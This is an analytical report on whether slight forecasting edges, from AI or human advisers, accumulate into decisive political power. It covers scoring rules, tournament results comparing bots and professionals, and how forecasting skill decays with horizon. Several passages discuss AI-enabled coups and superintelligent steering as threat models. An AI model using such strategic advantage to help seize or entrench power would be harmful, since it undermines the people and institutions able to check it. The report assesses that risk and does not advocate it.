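# Whether small forecasting advantages add up to decisive political power

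## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Political forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events such as elections, resignations, wars and coups. Researchers score forecasters against what happens, and some people are reliably more accurate than others. AI systems now compete with the best of them. A better forecaster should make better political decisions, at least some of the time. People disagree about how much better forecasting helps, and about whether a slight advantage, used repeatedly, could lead to control that nobody else can undo.

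In a hypothetical capital, two factions, A and B, have equal money, votes and friends in the army. Over several years they contest a hundred decisions, such as who chairs the budget committee, when to call a vote and whom to promote. Faction A has an adviser, which might be a person, a team or a computer program, whose probability estimates are slightly more accurate. One spring, there is a 70% chance that a small coalition partner will abandon the government within the month. A's adviser puts the chance at 70% and B's analysts put it at 60%, so A starts preparing for an early election and B delays its preparations. On most questions a gap of that size changes neither faction's plans, but occasionally it does. In this example, A wins 54 of the hundred decisions when it would otherwise have won 50.

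One view is that those four extra wins are the start of a much larger advantage, and the other is that luck and the unpredictability of politics will outweigh them.

### The case that gains accumulate

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the general argument, in response to the idea that diminishing returns to computing will keep AI weak. In competition, a small lead in skill can earn a disproportionately large reward. A runner who is faster by a fraction of a second wins the race, and an investor who gains an extra 1% a year can build a fortune. Repetition also favors the more skilled side, because luck tends to cancel out over many decisions while skill keeps helping. Small improvements also multiply when success requires several steps in a row. A plan of five steps, each of which works 80% of the time, succeeds 33% of the time. If each step works 84% of the time, the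 plan succeeds 42% of the time.

Branwen's worked example is chess. The standard rating formula gives the 2016 version of the program Komodo an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and Branwen calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. His calculation treats the expected score as a win rate, although the score counts a draw as half a win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument about another chess program, Stockfish, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An onlooker can easily predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves, and they expect the same of AI systems that steer events in the world.

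The arithmetic is sound, but 94% is not a small edge. A side that wins 54% of games wins only 57% of best-of-five matches, and one that wins 64% of games wins 75% of matches. A slight advantage needs a longer series to have much effect. If faction A has a 54% chance of winning each of a hundred decisions, and the outcomes are independent, it has roughly a 75% chance of winning more than it loses.

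The claim is most alarming in a coup or an acute crisis because these seem to compress the series into days or hours. In that time the two factions must judge which officers will obey, which ministers will resign and whether a crowd will return tomorrow. The side that judges worse has little time to find a better adviser, and it may also lose the courts and the army command through which it would ordinarily recover. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that exclusive access to superhuman strategic planning could strengthen coups, but its subject is AI that surpasses top human experts, a much larger advantage than A's.

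### The case that noise absorbs them

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that forecasting has an "irreducible error", which comes from chance and which no forecaster can remove, and that trained people are already near that limit. According to Prospect, which gives political revolutions as an example, they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events. If they are right, AI is especially unlikely to provide an advantage in forecasting coups.

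Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson reach a related conclusion from physics in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). In a chaotic system, any uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. If errors double every day, measuring the present twice as precisely adds one day of useful prediction, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely adds only about ten. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) apply similar reasoning to the strategies of companies and states, where they expect the advantage of skill to fade as plans reach further ahead.

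Heninger and Johnson concede that unpredictability is harder to prove for messy systems than for textbook ones, and a parliament is messier than the atmosphere. Readers of their post objected that an actor doesn't need to predict what it can steer. A good pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and avoids the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. Another reader replied that opponents steer too, and that by watching and correcting continually they can undo a cleverer rival's push with much less intelligence. Politics seems more like this contest than like the weather, since faction B will do its best to spoil whatever faction A has foreseen.

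The two sides are also partly talking about different stretches of time. Chaos limits a plan for the next decade much more than one for the next six hours, and the most dramatic version of the opposing claim is about those six hours. The argument from irreducible error applies to both periods, because if chance decides whether a colonel obeys, that uncertainty remains however short the forecast.

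Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that he has thought about Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction longer than any other of theirs and has found no decisive refutation. He still leans against it, at about 70 to 30, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). For now their prediction stands. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a public test called ForecastBench, found in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that its results fit parity better than outperformance. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.)

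### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a given date, as when A's adviser gives a 70% chance that the coalition partner will leave. A single outcome cannot show whether the forecast was right. If the partner stays, the adviser may still have been right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Judging the adviser therefore requires many forecasts.

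The most familiar test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about seventy happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of all coalition crises end in an early election, an analyst who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which crises will end that way.

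Two scores catch the difference. The Brier score is the average of

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened, and higher, meaning closer to zero, is better. With natural logarithms single forecasts score as follows.

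| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes differently. If a forecaster raises a probability from 90% to 99% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty rises by about a fifth, while the log penalty doubles. The log score is therefore more informative for an actor who might stake everything on one forecast that seems nearly certain.

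Over many cases like the coalition example, each with a true chance of 70%, A's forecast of 70% averages a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. B's forecast of 60% averages 0.22. A's predictive edge, the amount by which its forecasts are more accurate than its rival's on the same questions, is therefore 0.01. No adviser could average below 0.21 without information that changes the 70% itself, so 0.21 is the irreducible error in this example. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how high the irreducible error is for real political questions.

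In one set of sports data that Scott Alexander discusses on Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets beat answering 50% to every question by about 0.04 Brier points. Professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat the same baseline by about 0.13, on questions that were mostly geopolitical. Sports leagues work hard to keep matches even, which nobody does for wars. The comparison is evidence against treating politics as a coin toss, but it doesn't show how much predictability the professionals missed.

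The definition of an edge includes the words "on the same questions" because, as Alexander points out in his earlier Astral Codex Ten post, a claim to get 85% of questions right means nothing unless we know how hard they were and how others did on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the kind of question matters too. ForecastBench's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle, whereas clients bring Good Judgment novel geopolitical problems with little data behind them. Good Judgment has an interest in saying so because it sells human forecasts, but it is right that an edge in forecasting football need not carry over to forecasting a mutiny.

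The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. In the coalition partner example, it was one month. Alexander asked in 2026 whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, a horizon of fourteen years. One AI system answered 7%, a second 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%. Their agreement proves little about their accuracy, since nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

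### From better forecasts to lasting power

An actor's success rate is the share of contested decisions it wins, which is distinct from the accuracy of its forecasts. A rate of 50% means that neither side has an advantage. Faction A wins 54 decisions in a hundred, so its success rate is 54%.

For illustration, this report assumes a success rate of 54% in the low case and 64% in the high case. These rates are loosely based on Alexander's estimates on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give it on average. Three rough analogies, one of them with the progress of chess programs, lead him to 54%, 56% and 62%. The low case matches his lowest estimate, and the high case is slightly above his highest. But his figures are probabilities given to an event, whereas a success rate measures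 how often an actor wins. Raising a forecast from 50% to 54% may change a close decision, or it may change nothing. Treating a 54% forecast as a 54% success rate therefore assumes the link between forecasting and winning that needs to be proved.

Winning more decisions, gaining more power and holding power that cannot be taken back are three separate outcomes, and much of the argument about accumulation conflates them. Faction A may win 54 minor appointments while faction B wins 46 decisions about budgets and commands. If each of B's wins is worth twice as much as each of A's, B comes out ahead by 92 points to 54. A higher success rate brings A more power only if its wins are worth, on average, at least roughly as much as its losses, and if it can turn one win into an advantage in the next contest.

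An actor that gains more power may still not dominate others. Barak argued in the discussion that followed his essay with Edelman that an AI that sought power but planned no better than people over the long term would be one more power-seeking actor in a world that already has them, and would not dominate the rest. Similarly, a faction with a good adviser can grow strong and still lose the next election.

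A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that rivals can no longer remove or constrain the actor who holds it. Suppose that changing the constitution requires a two-thirds vote in a 100-seat assembly. With 60 seats, faction A governs, but voters can still remove it. With 67, it can rewrite the rules for removing it. If the courts and the army accept the new rules, the seven extra seats have made its majority permanent, or close to it. Going from 53 seats to 60, also a gain of seven, had no such effect. Forethought describes the extreme case, in which coup leaders use AI systems to preserve their rule indefinitely.

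### The questions an assessor must answer

Deciding whether faction A's adviser is merely convenient or dangerous requires answering a series of questions, and a firm "no" to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. How large is the predictive edge, on questions like those the actor really faces?
2. How quickly does it shrink as the forecast horizon lengthens?
3. When does a better forecast lead to a better decision, and when does it change nothing?
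4. How fast do small gains grow over repeated decisions?
5. Could a single defeat put the actor out of the contest before the gains arrive?
6. What has happened in quantitative trading, where firms live on small edges and keep count of them?
7. Do the actor's decisions fail together because they all rely on one model?
8. Will rivals copy the adviser, combine against its owner or otherwise stop the gains from accumulating?
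9. Does a coup turn on predicting events, or on what soldiers and officials expect of one another?
10. In a crisis, how much is it worth to decide sooner?
11. With all of these answers combined, does the actor reach a decisive advantage in the low case, in the high case, or in neither?

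## How large the forecasting edge is

A fair test of faction A's edge has to use questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Anyone reporting the result also has to state how good faction B's analysts are, because an adviser with a large edge over weak analysts may have none over strong ones.

A forecaster can also get a respectable score with little skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models without web access on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and always answering with the overall share of events that happened would have scored 0.216. Compared with that second baseline, reading the questions improved Claude's scores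 by only 0.024 to 0.033.

### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus runs the closest thing to a fair measurement, a series of tournaments called FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their forecasting records, forecast the same 99 questions as AI bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

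The score for each yes-or-no question was

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right),$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what in fact happened. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Roughly speaking, where the professionals gave 70% to the true outcome, the bots gave 69%, and the interval stretches from 67% to 72%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20.03, which on the same reading is 57% against the professionals' 70%.

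The gap has since narrowed again, though the change could be due to chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the gap at 0.26 points in the professionals' favor (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

In the coalition example, Faction A's 70% against B's 60% is an edge of about 2.2 points on this scale. That is larger than either of the 2026 gaps, but the spring tournament would still have been too small to detect it reliably.

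The best bots and the best human forecasters are now hard to tell apart in accuracy, but both are well ahead of a faction that carelessly uses whatever AI program is at hand. In the summer tournament, Wilson also pooled all 274 bots into one team, and it trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5th, at the end of the summer 2026 season, and others came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. But the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten, and its standings change a lot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from August 20th with humans in second and third place, but sixteen days later a bot was second. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring, and only two of that season's ten best humans were still in the top ten partway through the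 summer. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, concludes that AI forecasters are now close to human performance, having thought a year earlier that they were not. "Close" seems right even though a bot won, because the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also awards points for being nearest to the truth for longest, so a bot that can work around the clock gains something from diligence as well as from judgment.

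### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of parity comes from a different design. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that the two would meet in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems had caught up. The institute tested whether their results were compatible with equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from a startup called Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

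The comparison rests on little data from human forecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the systems answered other questions later, so the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating of their forecasts, whereas teams consistently beat individuals in its own research. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

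Half of ForecastBench's questions pose a further difficulty because they come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see a recent market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalyzed 423,396 forecasts on these questions to find out who had improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did demonstrably worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Without the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its 100-point index, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by copying it.

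Two entries came close to a proven lead. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score 0.017 better than the market's on 57 questions, and Cassi's system was 0.022 better on its own set of questions. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge both without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had come top of the same leaderboard.

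An adviser that repeats a public price gives faction A no advantage, since B can read the price too. A needs information that the price lacks, and an adviser can supply some of it even while being less accurate than the price overall. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four older open models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but mixing the models' answers into those forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, improved them by 3.35%. The models contributed more where few people were trading or forecasting. Questions about a rival's private intentions probably attract few forecasters, but the adviser may also find little to read about them.

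### Why old questions flatter a forecaster

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often run a backtest, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. The score may then measure the model's memory instead of its forecasting skill. If a vendor tests an AI adviser on the coups of the past decade, for example, a good score may show only that the training data included reports of them.

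Cutting off the training data before the event does not fully solve the problem if the model can search the web. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, point out that publishers revise articles after the date printed on them, and that search engines rank pages partly based on what happened later. A search restricted to articles from before a resignation can therefore still turn up signs of it. They instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and kept their system from retrieving anything from the last month before a question resolved. They also had to remove hints from the wording of the questions. When they left the hints in, training made their model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to pick up clues that real questions don't contain.

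Backtests inflate scores by varying amounts. Li and colleagues found no sudden drop in the Claude models' performance on questions from after their training data ended, and the average scores before and after that date differ by at most about 0.03. But heavily traded questions were harder than obscure ones only after that date, as one would expect if the models half-remembered famous events. Attempts to seize power are famous events, so backtests are likely to be least trustworthy on the questions that matter most here.

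### How much room is left above the best humans

A tie between the best AI systems and the best people would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would also occur briefly if AI were overtaking people. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was describing AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on ordinary questions but unproven on conditional ones. FutureEval is the fairer test of the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor specified trained people in teams with simple tools, and the Metaculus professionals can confer. The bots have not surpassed those professionals. The comparison will become harder to interpret as human forecasters come to use AI for their own research.

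The best evidence for a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy is a 2010 study, older than any of these systems, in which Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for American football and 6% smaller for film revenues. Daniel Reeves now suggests that the simple models may already have been near the limit of what can be predicted, with chance accounting for most of the remaining error.

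Alexander objects that leagues deliberately keep matches even. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this and repeated their analysis on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, about 37% of the total. The typical error of a model that knew only which team was at home rose from 14.5 points to 15.1 in these games. A model that also knew the teams' records had an error of 13.5, and the two markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2. So the markets' advantage over the model that used records stayed small even in uneven games. Alexander isn't convinced, and he has a point about politics, because even mismatched teams in such a league are fairly close in strength. Still, the study weakens the assumption that a more sophisticated method must find much that a simple one misses.

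Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, Metaculus professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Each of his three estimates for the best possible AI assumes that the AI's gain over the best humans would resemble some earlier gain.

- If AI improves on the best humans by as much as the 2010 markets improved on simple models, it stops at 56, which he converts to an average of 54% for an event that happens when the market says 50%.
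- If the gain matches the lead of Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters, AI reaches 65, and the average is 56%.
- If the gain is like that of chess programs over grandmasters, AI reaches 85, and the average is 62%. Alexander estimates that the best human players are about three pawns short of perfect play, or three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then triples the gap between Samotsvety and the Metaculus professionals.

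He calls this napkin math and says he relied increasingly on AI to do it. The chess figure is the weakest, because there is no basis for equating a gap between two groups of forecasters with a gap between two groups of chess players. Chandak and colleagues say that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, and that nobody yet knows what it is.

### What "54%" means

Alexander's lowest figure, an average probability, can belong to a forecaster who is right much more often than 54% of the time.

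Take 200 questions on which the market says 50%. A's adviser says 64% on a hundred of them and 36% on the other hundred, so its forecasts sit 14 points either side of the market. If it is well calibrated, 64 events happen in the first group and 36 in the second, a hundred in all. The average probability it gave to those hundred events is

$$\frac{64 \times 64\% + 36 \times 36\%}{100} = 53.9\%.$$

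By Alexander's measure, then, this is a 54% forecaster. But suppose that the adviser bets at even odds, for the event when it says 64% and against it when it says 36%. It wins 64 bets in each group, or 64% of them. In general, if calibrated forecasts sit a distance $d$ either side of one half, the favored side wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + d$, while the average probability given to the true outcome is

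$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+d\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-d\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2d^2.$$

The Brier score improves on the market's 0.25 by $d^2$, here about 0.02. Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so the average improvement looks modest even when the bets go well.

The result also depends on how the adviser's insight is spread across the questions. Suppose instead that it knows the answer for certain on 16 of the 200 questions and knows nothing about the other 184. Its average is again 54%, but it now wins the 16 bets and half of the rest, which is 108 in all, or 54%. An average of 54% is compatible with any rate of winning bets from 54%, when the adviser is certain about a few questions and ignorant about the rest, to 64%, when it has a little insight into every question. The low case and the high case happen to lie at the two ends of this range.

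Averaging log scores gives yet another answer. For the adviser who says 64% or 36%, the average log score is

$$0.64 \ln 0.64 + 0.36 \ln 0.36 = -0.653,$$

and a constant probability of 52% would earn the same. The adviser that one method calls a 54% forecaster is a 52% forecaster by the other. Conversely, if Alexander's 54% were an average of this second kind, the forecasts would have to sit 19 points either side of the market, and the favored side would win 69% of the time. His post doesn't specify the method. For his highest figure, 62%, the favored side wins 74% of the time on the first reading and 82% on the second, if the insight is evenly spread.

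The table converts between these measures for a calibrated forecaster whose rival always says 50%. The last column uses FutureEval's scale.

| Distance from 50% | Favored side wins | Average probability given to the truth | Same, from log scores | Brier improvement | FutureEval points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 54% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| 14 points | 64% | 53.9% | 52.0% | 0.020 | 4.0 |
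| 17 points | 67% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 0.029 | 5.9 |
| 24 points | 74% | 61.5% | 56.4% | 0.058 | 12.0 |

The edge in the first row would be hard to measure in a tournament. Winning 54% of even bets takes a lead of only 0.3 FutureEval points, about the size of the professionals' lead in summer 2026. The spring tournament, with 99 questions, could measure a lead only to within about 3.6 points either way. If results varied as much from question to question as they did then, narrowing that margin to 0.3 points would take roughly 13,000 questions. Even if the two forecasters never differed by more than 4 points, it would take about 2,400. Either Faction A or Faction B could therefore have the low-case edge without either of them being able to tell.

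Winning bets is also easier than winning decisions, because a bettor can take whichever side the forecast favors. If A needs a budget to pass and its adviser correctly gives the budget a 36% chance, A still needs it to pass, and can only postpone the vote, look for allies or limit its losses. If the forecast matters in only two decisions out of seven, and A wins 64% of those and half of the others, its overall success rate is 54%.

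## How the edge shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead

A forecaster who has an edge on questions that resolve next month may not have one on questions that resolve in ten years. Faction A's adviser may be better than Faction B's analysts at judging whether a budget will pass in June, but no better at judging who will govern a decade from now. Barak and Edelman expect this pattern from any forecaster, human or machine.

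In this argument, forecasting error grows with the horizon but eventually levels off, because a forecaster who cannot tell how events will unfold can still use a simple rule, such as predicting from the share of governments that fall in a typical year. Beyond the horizon at which the best analysis does no better than that rule, extra skill gives no advantage.

Some questions are also too easy for skill to help. Barak and Edelman quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose first rule for would-be superforecasters is to skip both "clocklike" questions, which rules of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer well, because effort helps most on the questions in between.

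An invented example shows the shape of the argument. Suppose that the answer to some yes-or-no question is "yes" half the time in the long run, and that anyone can see how matters stand today. With each extra month of horizon, A loses a tenth of its remaining advantage over a coin toss and B loses a fifth. The chances of calling the outcome correctly $h$ months ahead are then

$$P_A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^h, \qquad P_B = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^h.$$

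| Horizon | A is right | B is right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 month | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| 3 months | 86.5% | 75.6% | 10.9 |
| 6 months | 76.6% | 63.1% | 13.5 |
| 1 year | 64.1% | 53.4% | 10.7 |
| 2 years | 54.0% | 50.2% | 3.8 |
| 3 years | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.1 |

A's edge grows as forecasts reach up to about six months ahead, then shrinks. At three years it is almost gone, although A's adviser still forecasts better on any test of shorter-range questions.

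Better methods can keep forecasts accurate further ahead. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) reports that five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. The point at which skill stops giving an advantage therefore depends on the forecaster's methods and data as well as on the subject.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that it seems to put humans close to the limit of long-range strategy, so that even a planet-sized computer would be little better than a person as a chief executive. That is a strong claim, but the argument about faction A doesn't depend on it. A's adviser is only slightly better than B's, so its edge could vanish at long range even if a far more capable forecaster could still make useful predictions there.

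### What leaders' test scores show

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-range decisions, and cite data from Dal Bó and colleagues on the army entrance test scores of Swedish men who later entered various occupations. The average man scores about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
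| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman say that politicians and chief executives must decide furthest ahead. They mostly earn more than the doctors and lawyers but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Even the heads of the large firms are only 0.85 standard deviations above average.

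The inference is weak. As one reader pointed out, if leadership also takes other qualities, selecting for them lowers leaders' average intelligence, however useful intelligence is. If firms picked the top one in a thousand people on the sum of nine unrelated and equally important qualities, including intelligence, those people would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence.

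The table also contains some evidence for the other side, since chief executives of larger firms score higher. A reader cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which used the same Swedish data and found that chief executives' cognitive ability rises modestly with their company's assets and their pay. Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He said that good evidence on intelligence and long-range planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the thesis.

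For politicians, the scores would also look the same if foresight mattered greatly in office but voters couldn't recognize it in a candidate. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies routinely overlook smarter chief executives, given how much they pay the ones they have. That reasoning doesn't extend to parliaments, because voters don't set pay by bidding for talent.

### Growth that never settles

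The researcher Vanessa Kosoy disputed the basis of the argument. A deck of cards shuffled often enough reaches a stationary state, in which the chance of each arrangement no longer depends on the original order, so knowing that order doesn't help you find the ace. Chaos destroys long-range forecasts in a similar way, Kosoy said, but the mathematical result requires a system whose possible states are bounded. Wealth and technology have no upper limit that matters on the time scales in question. They have grown for a long time without reaching a stationary state, and she concluded that this leaves ample room for an AI to plan further ahead than people can.

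Barak replied that one can split such a process into a trend, which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and chaotic movement around it, which is noise in the long run. Kosoy countered that fast and slow processes affect one another, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to what must happen this year.

Barak's reply has some force in a contest between two factions, A and B, because B can see a trend as well as A can. If the suburbs are growing, both will recruit there. A gains an edge only from a slow change that B has missed or refuses to believe in. But Kosoy identifies something that error curves leave out. A faction that builds up money, members and skilled staff carries them into years it cannot foresee, and it doesn't have to predict a crisis in 2040 to enter it stronger than its rival. This works less well for seats in an assembly, because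 a faction's share can never exceed 100% and voters often take seats back.

### Accuracy at different horizons

Direct evidence on political questions indicates that forecasting skill remains useful well beyond a few weeks. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than ordinary forecasters were 60 days before it. If the ordinary forecasters' judgments at 60 days were informative, then skill was still useful on those questions at 300 days. But the two groups differed greatly in ability, and B's analysts are presumably better than the average tournament volunteer.

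Over decades, whether experts keep an advantage depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes, where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. The researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance than most political questions would. A nuclear program, for example, takes years and leaves traces, so it is easier to foresee than a party leader's sudden resignation.

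The subject of a forecast matters at short range too. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied how language models reasoned about the opening of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the models' training data ended. For each of 11 moments between February 27th and March 6th, they gave the models only earlier news and asked for probabilities on a few questions about what would follow, for a total of 42 questions. Each question had at least a week to resolve.

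The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, identified that insurers could effectively close a shipping route without a blockade by canceling cover. But Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a much higher probability than Claude or GPT-5.4 that Britain would join the war directly, apparently because it gave too much weight to opposition politicians demanding British involvement and too little to the absence of British warships in the Gulf. The models also differed on whether diplomatic talks or the military buildup better indicated American intentions.

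All these forecasts looked only weeks ahead, so even short-range forecasts can be unreliable. An adviser that can trace the effects of a fuel shortage may still misjudge which politicians matter. The evidence is mostly qualitative, and the researchers warn that an event that hadn't happened by their cutoff may still happen. But they did record the models' forecasts shifting from quick containment toward a long conflict as news arrived. A faction that committed itself on the first day would have been stuck with a plan based on the initial forecast.

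### When new forecasts can replace long ones

The economist Kenneth Arrow was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. He recalled that some of his colleagues had to forecast a month ahead, found that their forecasts were no better than chance, and asked to stop. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, examine how much planning really needs them. In their model, an actor chooses a position in every period and does best when the position suits current conditions. Suppose that faction A decides each month how many organizers to employ in a northern province. Its loss for the month is

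$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X - \theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(X - X_{\text{prev}})^2,$$

where $X$ is the number it employs, $\theta$ is the number that conditions turn out to require, $X_{\text{prev}}$ is last month's number and $\alpha$ sets the cost of changing. Because the formula squares the change, hiring ten people at once costs ten times as much as hiring one a month for ten months. That favors long-range forecasts, which give A time to move gradually.

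Every month A receives new forecasts for all the months to come. It might first estimate December's needs in March, then revise the estimate each month until December arrives. Millner and Heyen prove that A's best choice is a weighted average,

$$X = aX_{\text{prev}} + b_0\mu_0 + b_1\mu_1 + b_2\mu_2 + \dots,$$

where $\mu_0$ is A's current estimate of what this month requires, $\mu_1$ its estimate for next month, and so on. If A values each month's results at 90% of the previous month's, their formulas give these weights:

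| Cost of changing ($\alpha$) | Last month's number | Estimate for this month | Next month | Month after | All later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 59% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% |

When change is free, A needs only the forecast for the current month. As change becomes more expensive, A relies less on forecasts and more on staying where it is, but later months receive a larger share of the weight that forecasts still have. Even at a cost of 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, estimates for more than two months ahead receive only 6% of the weight.

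The value of making a forecast more accurate is a separate calculation, and the improvement can be worth more further ahead. Suppose that A starts with no useful forecasts, that changing costs 1, and that A's uncertainty rises steeply with distance. (The precision of its initial beliefs is one divided by their variance, and the square of that precision falls by 20% with each further month.) By Millner and Heyen's formula, a small gain in accuracy five months ahead is then worth about 1.9 times as much as the same gain one month ahead, because there is more uncertainty to remove and more time to act.

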